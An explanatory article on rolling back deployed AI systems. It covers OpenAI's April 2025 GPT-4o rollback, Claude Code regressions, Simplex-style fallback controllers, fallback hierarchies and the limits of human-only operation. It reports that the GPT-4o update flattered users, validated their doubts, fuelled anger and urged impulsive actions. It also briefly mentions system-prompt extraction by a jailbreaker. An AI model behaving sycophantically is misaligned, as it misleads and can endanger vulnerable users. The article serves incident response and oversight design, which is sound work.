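# Rolling back deployed AI systems: what to revert to, how to revert quickly, and approvals that expire

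## What a rollback changes in a deployed AI system

A rollback replaces a deployed AI system's current configuration with an earlier or safer one. The configuration is everything that determines how the system behaves: the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), the tools and permissions, the data the system looks up, the filters, the thresholds, and the routing of each request to a particular model. The practice comes from ordinary software, where engineers restore the old release first when a new one has a problem, then look for the bug.

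Operators of AI systems do the same. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers ended 15.2% of the serious incidents with a rollback and only 7.6% by fixing code. Code bugs had caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, so engineers ended most of those without first fixing the bug.

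It is harder to know when to roll back an AI system and what the rollback has achieved. ChatGPT users experienced a well-documented example in spring 2025.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The rollout finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of the truth. It flattered them and, according to OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

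Changes to training caused the problem. OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This update included a new reward signal (a score used in training to make some responses more likely) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

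The update went ahead because its offline evaluations, fixed tests that a company runs on a model before release, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in the test preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

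Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off before launch. Accounts differ on how plain the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss it. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to support the testers' concerns. It gave more weight to the favorable metrics it did have and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

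The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

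Exposure time runs from the start of a failure until the faulty configuration stops acting. Here it was between four and five days, depending on whether one counts from when the first users received the configuration on Thursday or from the end of the rollout on Friday. The reversion took roughly one of those days. Noticing the failure and deciding to revert took the rest, so even an instant reversion would have left most of the exposure.

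A rollback's fallback target is the state it returns the system to. OpenAI's was a version from late March that staff called GG. The rollback removed only what the April update had added, and GG was already sycophantic. Altman had written that the last couple of updates, GG among them, had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went no further back because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG became the default again, and OpenAI did not introduce a markedly less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. The same reporters found nearly 50 cases of people in mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but they did not sort the cases by model version, so the figure doesn't measure the harm done by reverting to GG.

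Engineers often speak of returning to the last known good version, meaning the most recent configuration with evidence that it worked acceptably in use. GG was the last version, but it is unclear whether anyone had good evidence about its sycophancy, since the company had no test for it.

### The layers of a configuration

OpenAI's two moves touched different things. Sunday's patch changed some text. Monday's rollback changed the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

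OpenAI patched the system prompt before it replaced the model, and at the time many people confused the two changes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the patch, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from the model. The patch replaced an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe" with one that asked for directness and warned against ungrounded flattery. The old instruction therefore seemed to be the cause, but OpenAI later confirmed that it was not, and Willison corrected his post to explain that the new prompt was a stopgap until the model was replaced. A prompt edit can dampen a tendency that comes from the weights, but it can't remove it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that telling a model not to be sycophantic may only teach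 it to avoid being obviously sycophantic.

Agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks by calling other software, have even more layers. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists prompts, runtime images (the packaged software an agent runs in), tools, permissions and approval policies among the items that a release can include and someone must identify and control. *ChronoMem* (2026) adds long-term memory, and proposes saving an agent's whole memory in numbered versions so that an operator can restore an earlier one.

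| Layer | What reverting it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Tendencies from training, along with any skills that came in the same update | Prompt, memory, tools, permissions |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone, length and conduct | Tendencies in the weights |
| Settings, thresholds and routing | How long the model reasons, when a case goes to a person, which model gets which request | The behaviour of each model once a request reaches it |
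| Tools and permissions | What the system can do from now on | Whatever it has already done |
| Retrieval data and memory | The documents and past conversations that the model reads before it answers | What the model absorbed in training |
| Filters | Which requests and answers get through | The answers the model produces behind the filter |

A rollback doesn't fix the problem if it reverts the wrong layer. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three unrelated changes. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed that on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug caused it to clear reasoning again on every later turn,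 which made the tool seem forgetful until a fix on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, and it removed the line on 20 April.

The exposure times were 34, 15 and 4 days. Restoring an older model would not have fixed any of these problems. Anthropic's API, which gives other developers access to the same models, was unaffected throughout. When Anthropic tested the prompt line on its own, one evaluation fell by 3% for both the new model, Opus 4.7, and its predecessor.

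Layers also depend on each other. Anthropic wrote that prompt line because Opus 4.7 was wordy. If an operator brings back an old model but keeps the new prompt, the combination may never have run before, and it would be a mistake to call it the last known good version. Chen and colleagues attribute 6.4% of the serious incidents at Microsoft to configuration updates that clashed with other components or with other versions of the same settings. Memory poses the same problem but is harder to notice, because a restored model still reads whatever memories the faulty one left behind unless somebody rolls those back too. OpenAI noted that a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

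### Failures that do not look like failures

Unlike a broken website, which usually stops responding and triggers an alarm, an AI system can fail while its monitoring shows no problem. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation and gives the example of a bank whose credit-scoring model is applied to a new group of customers. The model still scores every application on time and in the right format, but its scores become less and less accurate. If the bank measures only downtime, it will not record an incident.

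In 14.5% of the serious incidents in the Microsoft data, the service returned bad answers without any error, or a content filter let through or blocked the wrong things. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Some of that gap exists because the AI services were new. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly half were still in development or preview, with monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service. The data also stop in early 2024 and come from one company. Still, making the monitors more sensitive is not an easy fix, because 11.0% of their alarms about AI services were already false, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

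Another difficulty is that the same input can produce different outputs. Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, but outputs can vary even with the randomness turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and getting 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. The variation arose because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds up numbers, which changes the rounding. When the experimenters rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered,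 all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the rewritten code took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

One bad answer before a rollback, or one good answer after it, therefore proves little. Only the rate of bad answers is informative, and estimating it takes many samples. Suppose an update doubles the share of harmful answers from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A tester who tries 100 prompts on the worse version has a chance of 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, of seeing no harmful answers. On the better version the chance is about 37%. A clean run of 100 therefore barely distinguishes the two versions, though the difference would be enormous across hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code. It found the early complaints hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did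 not at first reproduce the faults.

### Rollback, shutdown, repair and retraining

People use "fix" for several different responses to a failure. A rollback swaps in another configuration and keeps the service running. A shutdown stops the system, so the service stops too unless something else takes over. A repair corrects the fault in the running configuration, as when Anthropic fixed its memory-clearing bug. Retraining changes the model's weights, which takes longer and produces a new version with unknown faults of its own.

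*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public statement on the affair, distinguishes the rollback from the slower work of fixing the model. The company had removed the update and restored an earlier version, but it was still testing new fixes and revising its training methods. The rollback gave it time for that work. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would need substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

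Under the EU AI Act's rule on corrective actions, set out on the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the Act must bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The rule does not list reverting to an earlier version. Reverting would presumably count as bringing the system into conformity, but only if the earlier version complied, and a company in OpenAI's position with GG could not assume that it did.

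The Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A safe state is one in which the system can do no further harm. Safety engineers use a slightly weaker definition. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from Microchip, which makes chips for cars and other products, describes it as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk.

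A fallback target is a mode of operating, and "off" may not qualify. Switching off a chatbot stops it from giving bad advice. But in another of Shelby's examples, a bank has replaced its rule-based monitoring of payments with a machine-learning model and scrapped the old rules. If the bank switches the model off, either nobody checks the payments or the payments stop. The bank needs a fallback target that can check payments, either the old rules, kept in working order, or human-only operation, in which people do the task with no AI output in the decision path.

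### Revert to what, how fast, and what if nobody looks

Windows has a small and fairly good rollback system that most computer users have seen. When a user changes the screen resolution, a prompt appears to confirm the change. Dell's *How to Change Display Settings in Windows* explains that if the user does not respond within 15 seconds, the screen automatically returns to the previous setting.

When a user changes the screen resolution, Windows restores the previous one, which the user was reading a moment earlier, unless the user confirms the change within 15 seconds. The designers had to decide what to revert to, how quickly to revert, and what to do if nobody responds. Anyone who deploys an AI system has to make the same three decisions. An AI configuration can follow the same kind of rule if its approval expires unless someone renews it.

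That last choice is easy to get wrong. During development of version 10.04 of the Linux distribution Ubuntu, Kitterman reported in *Display settings change defaults to keep, not revert* that the same box in the KDE desktop kept the new setting unless the user rejected it. Anyone whose screen had become unreadable was stuck, because rejecting the change meant finding a button they could no longer see. The developers treated this as a bug and fixed it.

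The comparison with display settings makes a bad AI update look easier to catch than it is, for two reasons. First, an unreadable screen is obvious at once, whereas OpenAI needed a weekend to be sure about HH and Anthropic needed a month to sort out the problems with Claude Code. Second, a user has to be able to see the screen to click "Keep changes", so the click shows that the screen works, whereas a manager can approve an AI system for another three months without reading any of its answers.

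## Choosing the state to revert to

Someone who runs an AI system can usually revert to one of six states: the previous version, a less capable model, fixed rules or a simple statistical model, the same system with a reduced scope, human-only operation, or a full stop. These are listed roughly from the smallest loss of service to the largest, but a greater loss of service doesn't necessarily make an option safer. For example, stopping a system that screens payments for fraud may do more harm than leaving a slightly faulty one running.

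Five criteria help to compare possible fallback configurations. The first is track record, meaning evidence that this exact configuration has done this job acceptably, including the part that has now gone wrong. The second is independence, which means that the fault is absent from the fallback and from anything that both it and the current configuration rely on. The third is capacity, the share of the work that the fallback can take over. The fourth is the time it takes to switch, measured until the fallback is handling every case. The fifth is the harm done by the switch itself, which can be serious even when the fallback works perfectly.

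### The previous version

The previous version is the usual choice and mostly a good one. It has done the same job for the same users, and it can handle the full load. But it may have the same fault as the version being withdrawn, because successive versions of a model tend to share most of their training data and methods. For example, OpenAI went back to GG, which was already sycophantic.

The operator therefore needs to know when the fault was introduced. If it came with the latest update, the previous version doesn't have it. If it is older but newly discovered, as when a user finds a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards), the previous version probably has it too. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to incident response for AI developers, describes pulling earlier versions from the market along with the current model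 if it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. An easy check is to run the inputs that caused the failure on the old version many times before sending users to it.

### A less capable model

Some models are dangerous because they are competent. For example, a model that can give real help with designing a pathogen is more dangerous than a weaker one that can't. O'Brien and colleagues describe a case in which a developer has evidence that someone is using its model for such a design and calls an emergency meeting. Safety-critical customers on an approved list keep the model, and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem.

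In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised to act if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could provide at once. It might use a less capable model for the risky subject only. If such interim measures fell short, it would replace the model with one below the danger threshold and bring the original back when the safeguards were ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a collection of developers' policies compiled by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reproduces the passage.

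Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, does not include this promise. Anthropic writes instead that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It commits to delays only in certain situations, for example when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Its reason is that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This concern about falling behind is less obviously a reason to stop naming a replacement for a model already in service, since temporarily swapping in an older model sets a developer back much less than halting development.

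Other developers' published commitments are mostly about stopping. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, if they find a risk they cannot sufficiently reduce, Microsoft will pause development and deployment, and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, will restrict deployment. Amazon will not deploy a model that exceeds its risk thresholds without adequate safeguards. The incident section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes teams that "mitigate and contain incidents" under an internal response plan, but it doesn't name a model or mode that would take over. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model with unacceptable risks, as necessary, then add safeguards and reassess the risks.

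These passages leave open what a hospital or bank that relies on the model would run the next morning. O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers and customers with safety-critical uses agree on fallbacks in advance and write them into their contracts. A customer without such an agreement has to arrange its own fallback.

A weaker model also has drawbacks as a rollback target. Even if it has worked well for years, it may never have run with the current prompt and tools. It will make more ordinary mistakes, and if it comes from the same developer, it may share flaws with the current model that are unrelated to capability.

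### Fixed rules and the Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long faced a similar problem: how to use a clever controller that nobody can fully verify. One of their answers is the Simplex architecture, which pairs it with a simple controller that they can verify. As Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe it, the design has three parts: a high-performance controller, a safe controller and a monitor that chooses between them. It works like this:

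1. Engineers set the safety limits. In the terms of *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state that respects all the limits is admissible.
2. They build the simple controller and work out its recoverable states, the ones from which it can keep the system within the limits from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable. A car a metre from a wall has not hit anything, but at high speed no brake can save it.
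3. The complex controller runs by default.
4. At each step, the monitor works out what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the simple one then took over. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) sets out this form of the check.
5. If that path could lead to an inadmissible state, the simple controller takes over immediately.
6. The monitor hands control back once it judges that to be safe.

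*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses the example of a rover whose simple controller only brakes. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 4 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres. Suppose an obstacle is 4.5 metres away, the monitor checks ten times a second, and the complex controller could accelerate the rover at 2 metres per second squared between checks. By the next check, the rover could have travelled 0.41 metres and reached 4.2 metres per second, from which it would need another 4.41 metres to stop. The total is 4.82 metres, so the simple controller has to take over now, while the rover can still stop in time, even though the complex controller has not yet done anything wrong.

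The point at which the fallback must take over depends on what it can still recover from, so with a better fallback the complex controller could run for longer. The same principle applies to Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

Keeping the fallback independent of the system it replaces takes extra work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a crash of the computer that both controllers share could disable both. Nesti and colleagues address part of this problem by putting a neural network and a simple controller in separate compartments on the same chip. The network ran under an ordinary operating system that they treated as untrustworthy, while the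 other compartment held the monitor, the safe controller and the connections to sensors and motors. An attacker who took over the network's compartment would not thereby control the fallback. The monitor could also switch to the safe controller when the network's output came too late. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum, which falls over within moments if the controller errs, and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. In both tests, the fallback prevented failures that the neural network would have caused.

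Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats sudden handovers as one of the main problems with the classical Simplex design, and proposes blending the two controllers' commands with weights that change with conditions. A customer whose conversation kept moving between two chatbots would have a milder version of the same problem.

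Most AI services have no equivalent of a braking distance, and nobody can calculate which states a person taking medical advice from a chatbot could recover from. But the method still works where the operator can measure something that matters, such as the length of a queue. Suppose a support desk promises a reply within two days and its staff can answer 1,200 enquiries a day. If enquiries arrive no faster than that, the staff can keep the promise with a queue of up to 2,400. If the AI system starts to fall behind, people should take over before the queue gets that long. If they waited until the first reply was late, the queue would already be too long for them to answer everyone on time.

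### A hierarchy of fallback models

In online services, the simple fallback is often a smaller statistical model. Trustly, a payments company, uses data from customers' banks to assess the risk of millions of payments a month. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company copes when part of its risk-assessment system fails.

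If a bank fails to supply some of the data, the system switches to a model that Trustly trained without that group of data. This is more predictable than running the main model with missing inputs, because engineers can measure the substitute's accuracy beforehand. If the main model is slow or unavailable, the system either tries again or uses another model. If every model service is down, a small model inside the main application takes over. It uses fewer inputs and little memory, and it works as long as the application does.

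The retries can leave no time for a fallback. If the customer's system waits 300 milliseconds for an answer and each attempt may take 100, three failed attempts use up all the time. Trustly's design allows the fallback models to run at the same time as the main one, so their answers are ready. Because this multiplies the computing work, Polleti and colleagues suggest doing it only for valuable payments.

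In Trustly's system, the fallbacks that depend on less also perform worse. On a standard measure of how well a model picks out rare cases such as fraud, the substitutes for missing data scored up to about 9% lower than the main model. The built-in model, which depends on the least, scored about 58% lower. That is tolerable because fewer than one payment in ten million reaches it, but it would be a poor choice for handling all of Trustly's payments for a week.

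A company also cannot prepare a fallback model for every case. Each fallback uses some of the groups of data but not all, so N groups allow at most 2^N − 2 fallbacks, which is 6 for three groups and 1,022 for ten. Polleti and colleagues put the maximum at N factorial, which is correct for three groups but too high for four or more. They advise keeping a few fallbacks and dropping any that performs no better than a simpler one, and that advice still holds.

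Trustly's hierarchy handles missing or corrupt data, outages and delays. A model that responds on time but gives wrong answers doesn't trigger any of its steps, and this is what happened in the ChatGPT and Claude Code failures. The design provides good states to revert to, but someone still has to notice when to revert.

### Reducing the scope

An operator can also keep the faulty system running but restrict it. For example, the operator can make an agent read-only by removing its permission to write files or send payments, take away some of its tools, or let it serve only some of its users.

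O'Brien and colleagues drew up the fullest early list of such measures, in five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its abilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. To restrict abilities or features, for example, a developer can filter outputs, shorten the text that the model can take in at once, or stop it from setting itself new goals. The developer can combine measures to suit the threat.

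In one invented scenario, a company raises the number of prompts its customers can send per hour. Agents built on the model become practical for the first time, and some of them run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and keeps it in place for several months. It doesn't need to replace the model, because the higher limit is what made the misuse practical.

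In another scenario, people find ways past a model's filters faster than its developer can close them. The developer considers keeping access open only for approved customers but rejects the idea, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and keep bypassing the filters.

The toolkit works only while the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models that anyone can download, because the developer couldn't enforce most of the restrictions on them. Reduced scope is also the least independent of the six targets, because the same faulty model is still running. For example, an agent limited to read-only access could still tell an engineer to delete a database.

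Reducing an AI system's scope is most useful when people can take over the cases it no longer handles. Imagine an insurer whose AI system decides 5,000 claims a day and whose staff can decide 1,000. If staff had to decide every claim, the backlog would grow by 4,000 a day. The insurer could instead send the 1,000 riskiest claims to staff each day and leave the rest with the AI system. This is reasonable only if the insurer knows that the fault is confined to those riskiest claims.

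### People, or nothing

Many regard human-only operation as the safest state to revert to because the model's faults can no longer affect decisions. However, it works only if enough people are available and still know how to do the task.

A full stop is quick and easy to understand, but it leaves users with no service. How much harm that does depends on who relies on the system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took its scientific model Galactica offline after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had time to become part of other people's products. They warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could kill people or do serious economic damage, and they expect companies to become less willing to pull a model as more customers build on it. For a few tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they doubt that any fallback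 plan is good enough and suggest it may be wiser to limit the AI's role from the start.

The table gives typical results for the six targets. The details of a deployment can change any of them.

| Fallback target | Known record | Independence from the fault | Capacity | Time to switch | Harm done by the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Good, if anyone measured what has now failed | Poor for faults older than the last update | Full | Minutes to about a day | Low, unless data or settings have changed since |
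| Less capable model | Often good, but perhaps not with the current prompt and tools | Good if the danger comes from capability | Full, if the computing power is ready | Minutes, if it is already running | Lost features and more ordinary mistakes |
| Fixed rules or simple model | Good if someone keeps it up to date | Good if it shares no data or machines | High volume, narrow range of cases | Under a second, if built in | Cruder decisions, sometimes an abrupt change |
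| Reduced scope | Mixed, since the reduced system may be untested | Poor, since the same model runs | Partial | Minutes | Some users or functions lose service |
| Human-only operation | Depends on recent practice | Good against faults in the model | Usually low | Hours to weeks | Delays and backlogs |
| Full stop | Easy to test | Complete for new outputs | None | Seconds to minutes | From trivial to severe |

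Every option in the table has a weakness. The previous version can handle the full load but may contain the same fault, and a full stop prevents new faulty outputs but handles none of the load. This is a reason to prepare at least two rollback targets with different weaknesses.

### How a sensible target can fail

The US brokerage Knight Capital made a disaster worse in 2012 by reverting to its old code. Its trading system was conventional software, but an AI operator could easily make the same mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in an October 2013 order.

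Knight had installed new code for routing customers' orders on seven of its eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. It kept buying and selling because a change in 2005 had disconnected its check on whether an order was complete.

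Knight's staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Flagged orders kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes the system made over 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had rolled back the code but left the flag as it was. The old code had run for years, but never with the new orders. Reverting to a state in which the whole system was disconnected from the market would have been crude but much better.

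Robotaxis run by the company Cruise were designed to pull over after a collision to get out of traffic. This fallback was right for most situations but dangerous when someone was under the car. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then began to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

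An investigation commissioned by Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over makes sense. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. In Simplex terms, the car began its safe manoeuvre from a state where it was unsafe. The car also failed the test of independence, because the system that misclassified the crash also chose the response to it.

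A rollback target can also become unsuitable while it is out of use. Companies that sell access to models retire old ones, and a rollback to a retired model produces only error messages. An old version may lack security fixes or be vulnerable to jailbreaks published since its release. It may also be unable to read data that the newer version stored in a different format. Even if it runs, it may be less accurate because conditions have changed. For example, a fraud model that performed very well on last year's fraud can perform poorly on this year's.

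### An eligibility checklist

Before naming a fallback target, an operator should have evidence that the answer to each of these questions is yes. A full stop is also a target, so the same requirement holds for the questions that apply to it.

- Does the plan name the whole configuration, including the prompt, tools, data and settings, and has that combination run together?
- Did someone measure its behaviour on the kind of failure that would lead to this rollback?
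- If the failure has already happened, have the inputs that caused it given acceptable results on the target, over enough runs to mean something?
- Can the target work if the current model, its data sources or its servers are broken or under an attacker's control?
- Does the choice of target rely on information that the faulty system doesn't supply?
- Can the target carry the expected load for as long as a repair might take? If not, who decides which cases go first?
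- Has someone timed a complete switch, and is that fast enough for the harm in question?
- Is the target safe to enter from the states in which the system is likely to fail, including halfway through a task?
- Is it still available from its provider, patched, and able to read today's data?
- Is there a second target, with different weaknesses, in case this one fails?

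## Human-only operation as the safest fallback: the case and its limits

When an AI system fails, the most cautious response seems to be to take it away and let people do the work. The case for treating human-only operation as the safest fallback target has five premises:

1. Organisations know how often people get the task wrong, because people did it for years before the AI arrived.
2. People don't share the model's fault, so the failure that led to the rollback won't continue after it.
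3. People work slowly, so a misunderstanding affects fewer cases before someone notices it.
4. Responsibility is clear, because a named person makes each decision.
5. Nobody has to approve an AI system. Every fallback that contains a model depends on someone's judgement that the model is acceptable, and a judgement of that kind has just turned out to be wrong.

For some tasks, all five premises are true. A small charity that uses a chatbot to draft replies to donors could switch it off immediately and lose very little. But several of the premises become less true the longer an organisation uses AI, and the argument also depends on enough people being available.

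### What the official guidance recommends

Two government documents recommend human fallbacks, but neither calls human-only operation the safest option.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) says that the public deserves a human fallback when an automated system fails or causes harm. It is mainly concerned with individual cases. If a signature-matching program rejects a voter's ballot, for example, the voter should be able to reach a person who can fix the problem. This is much less work than having people take over every case. The Blueprint values people as a check on automated systems but concedes that they make mistakes too. It says that the fallback should be quick, that staff should be trained regularly, and that the organisation should maintain the process for as long as the automated system is in use.

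*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the use of AI in computers that control physical equipment, such as dams and water treatment plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. They want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that reverts to "traditional automation or manual" operation, and they want operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems. Either a conventional controller or a human operator would therefore meet the recommendation for a fallback. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need if it failed.

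The stronger view is common in practice, though people mostly assume it rather than defend it at length. Shelby writes that organisations routinely cite human oversight as their safeguard against AI failure, often without checking that the people could do the job.

### Human error rates after working with AI

The best evidence on whether a human error rate can go out of date comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

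A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

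The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later group had fewer women (55%, compared with 62%) and more patients under sedation. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, and the higher share of men should have raised the detection rate, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. Other doubts are harder to dismiss. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could matter a great deal, and that it is unclear whether all the later patients were assigned to an examination without AI purely at random. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and general trends over time.

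The drop was also larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers took this as a sign that AI affects even highly skilled doctors. But chance would produce the same pattern, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was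 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for the mix of patients, the researchers found no real change in the less experienced group between the periods before and after AI. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after AI than before, and five did better.

The Polish doctors were tested while still using AI on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and their examinations without it came, on average, four to six months after those with it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided performance only temporarily. If so, the recovery does little to help a fallback, because staff begin human-only operation straight after working with AI, much as in Poland, and the AI may be back before their skills are. With one doubtful study on one side and a small trial on the other, nobody can say how large this effect is or whether it occurs in other kinds of work, so an operator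 should treat the old human error rate as an estimate to check.

Even with no loss of skill, people may do worse than the AI usually does. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, if the AI were switched off, doctors would find adenomas in about 80 fewer patients per 1,000. But the benefit varies a lot from place to place. Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference in a three-month trial and stopped using the tool, and the experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from theirs. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, notes that many of the extra adenomas are tiny and that no randomised trial has yet shown that the tools reduce cancer.

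An operator therefore has to compare people with the faulty AI on the operator's own task. Suppose a system that screens scans normally misses 10 tumours in 1,000, and people working without it miss 30. If a fault raises the system's misses to 20, switching to people would make things worse. If the fault raises them to 50, or if nobody can tell how many tumours the system is missing, people are the better choice.

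### Mistakes that outlast the model

People working without an AI system can still act on mistakes it made earlier. The White House describes a hospital patient who could not get pain medication because software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system. Switching off the software would not have helped her if the dog's prescriptions had stayed in her file.

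CISA also warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it. CISA gives no measurement of this, but Zhou cites a study of eye movements that suggests how it might happen. Doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking polyps for them. Someone who has learned to wait for the marker may keep looking the same way for a while after it disappears.

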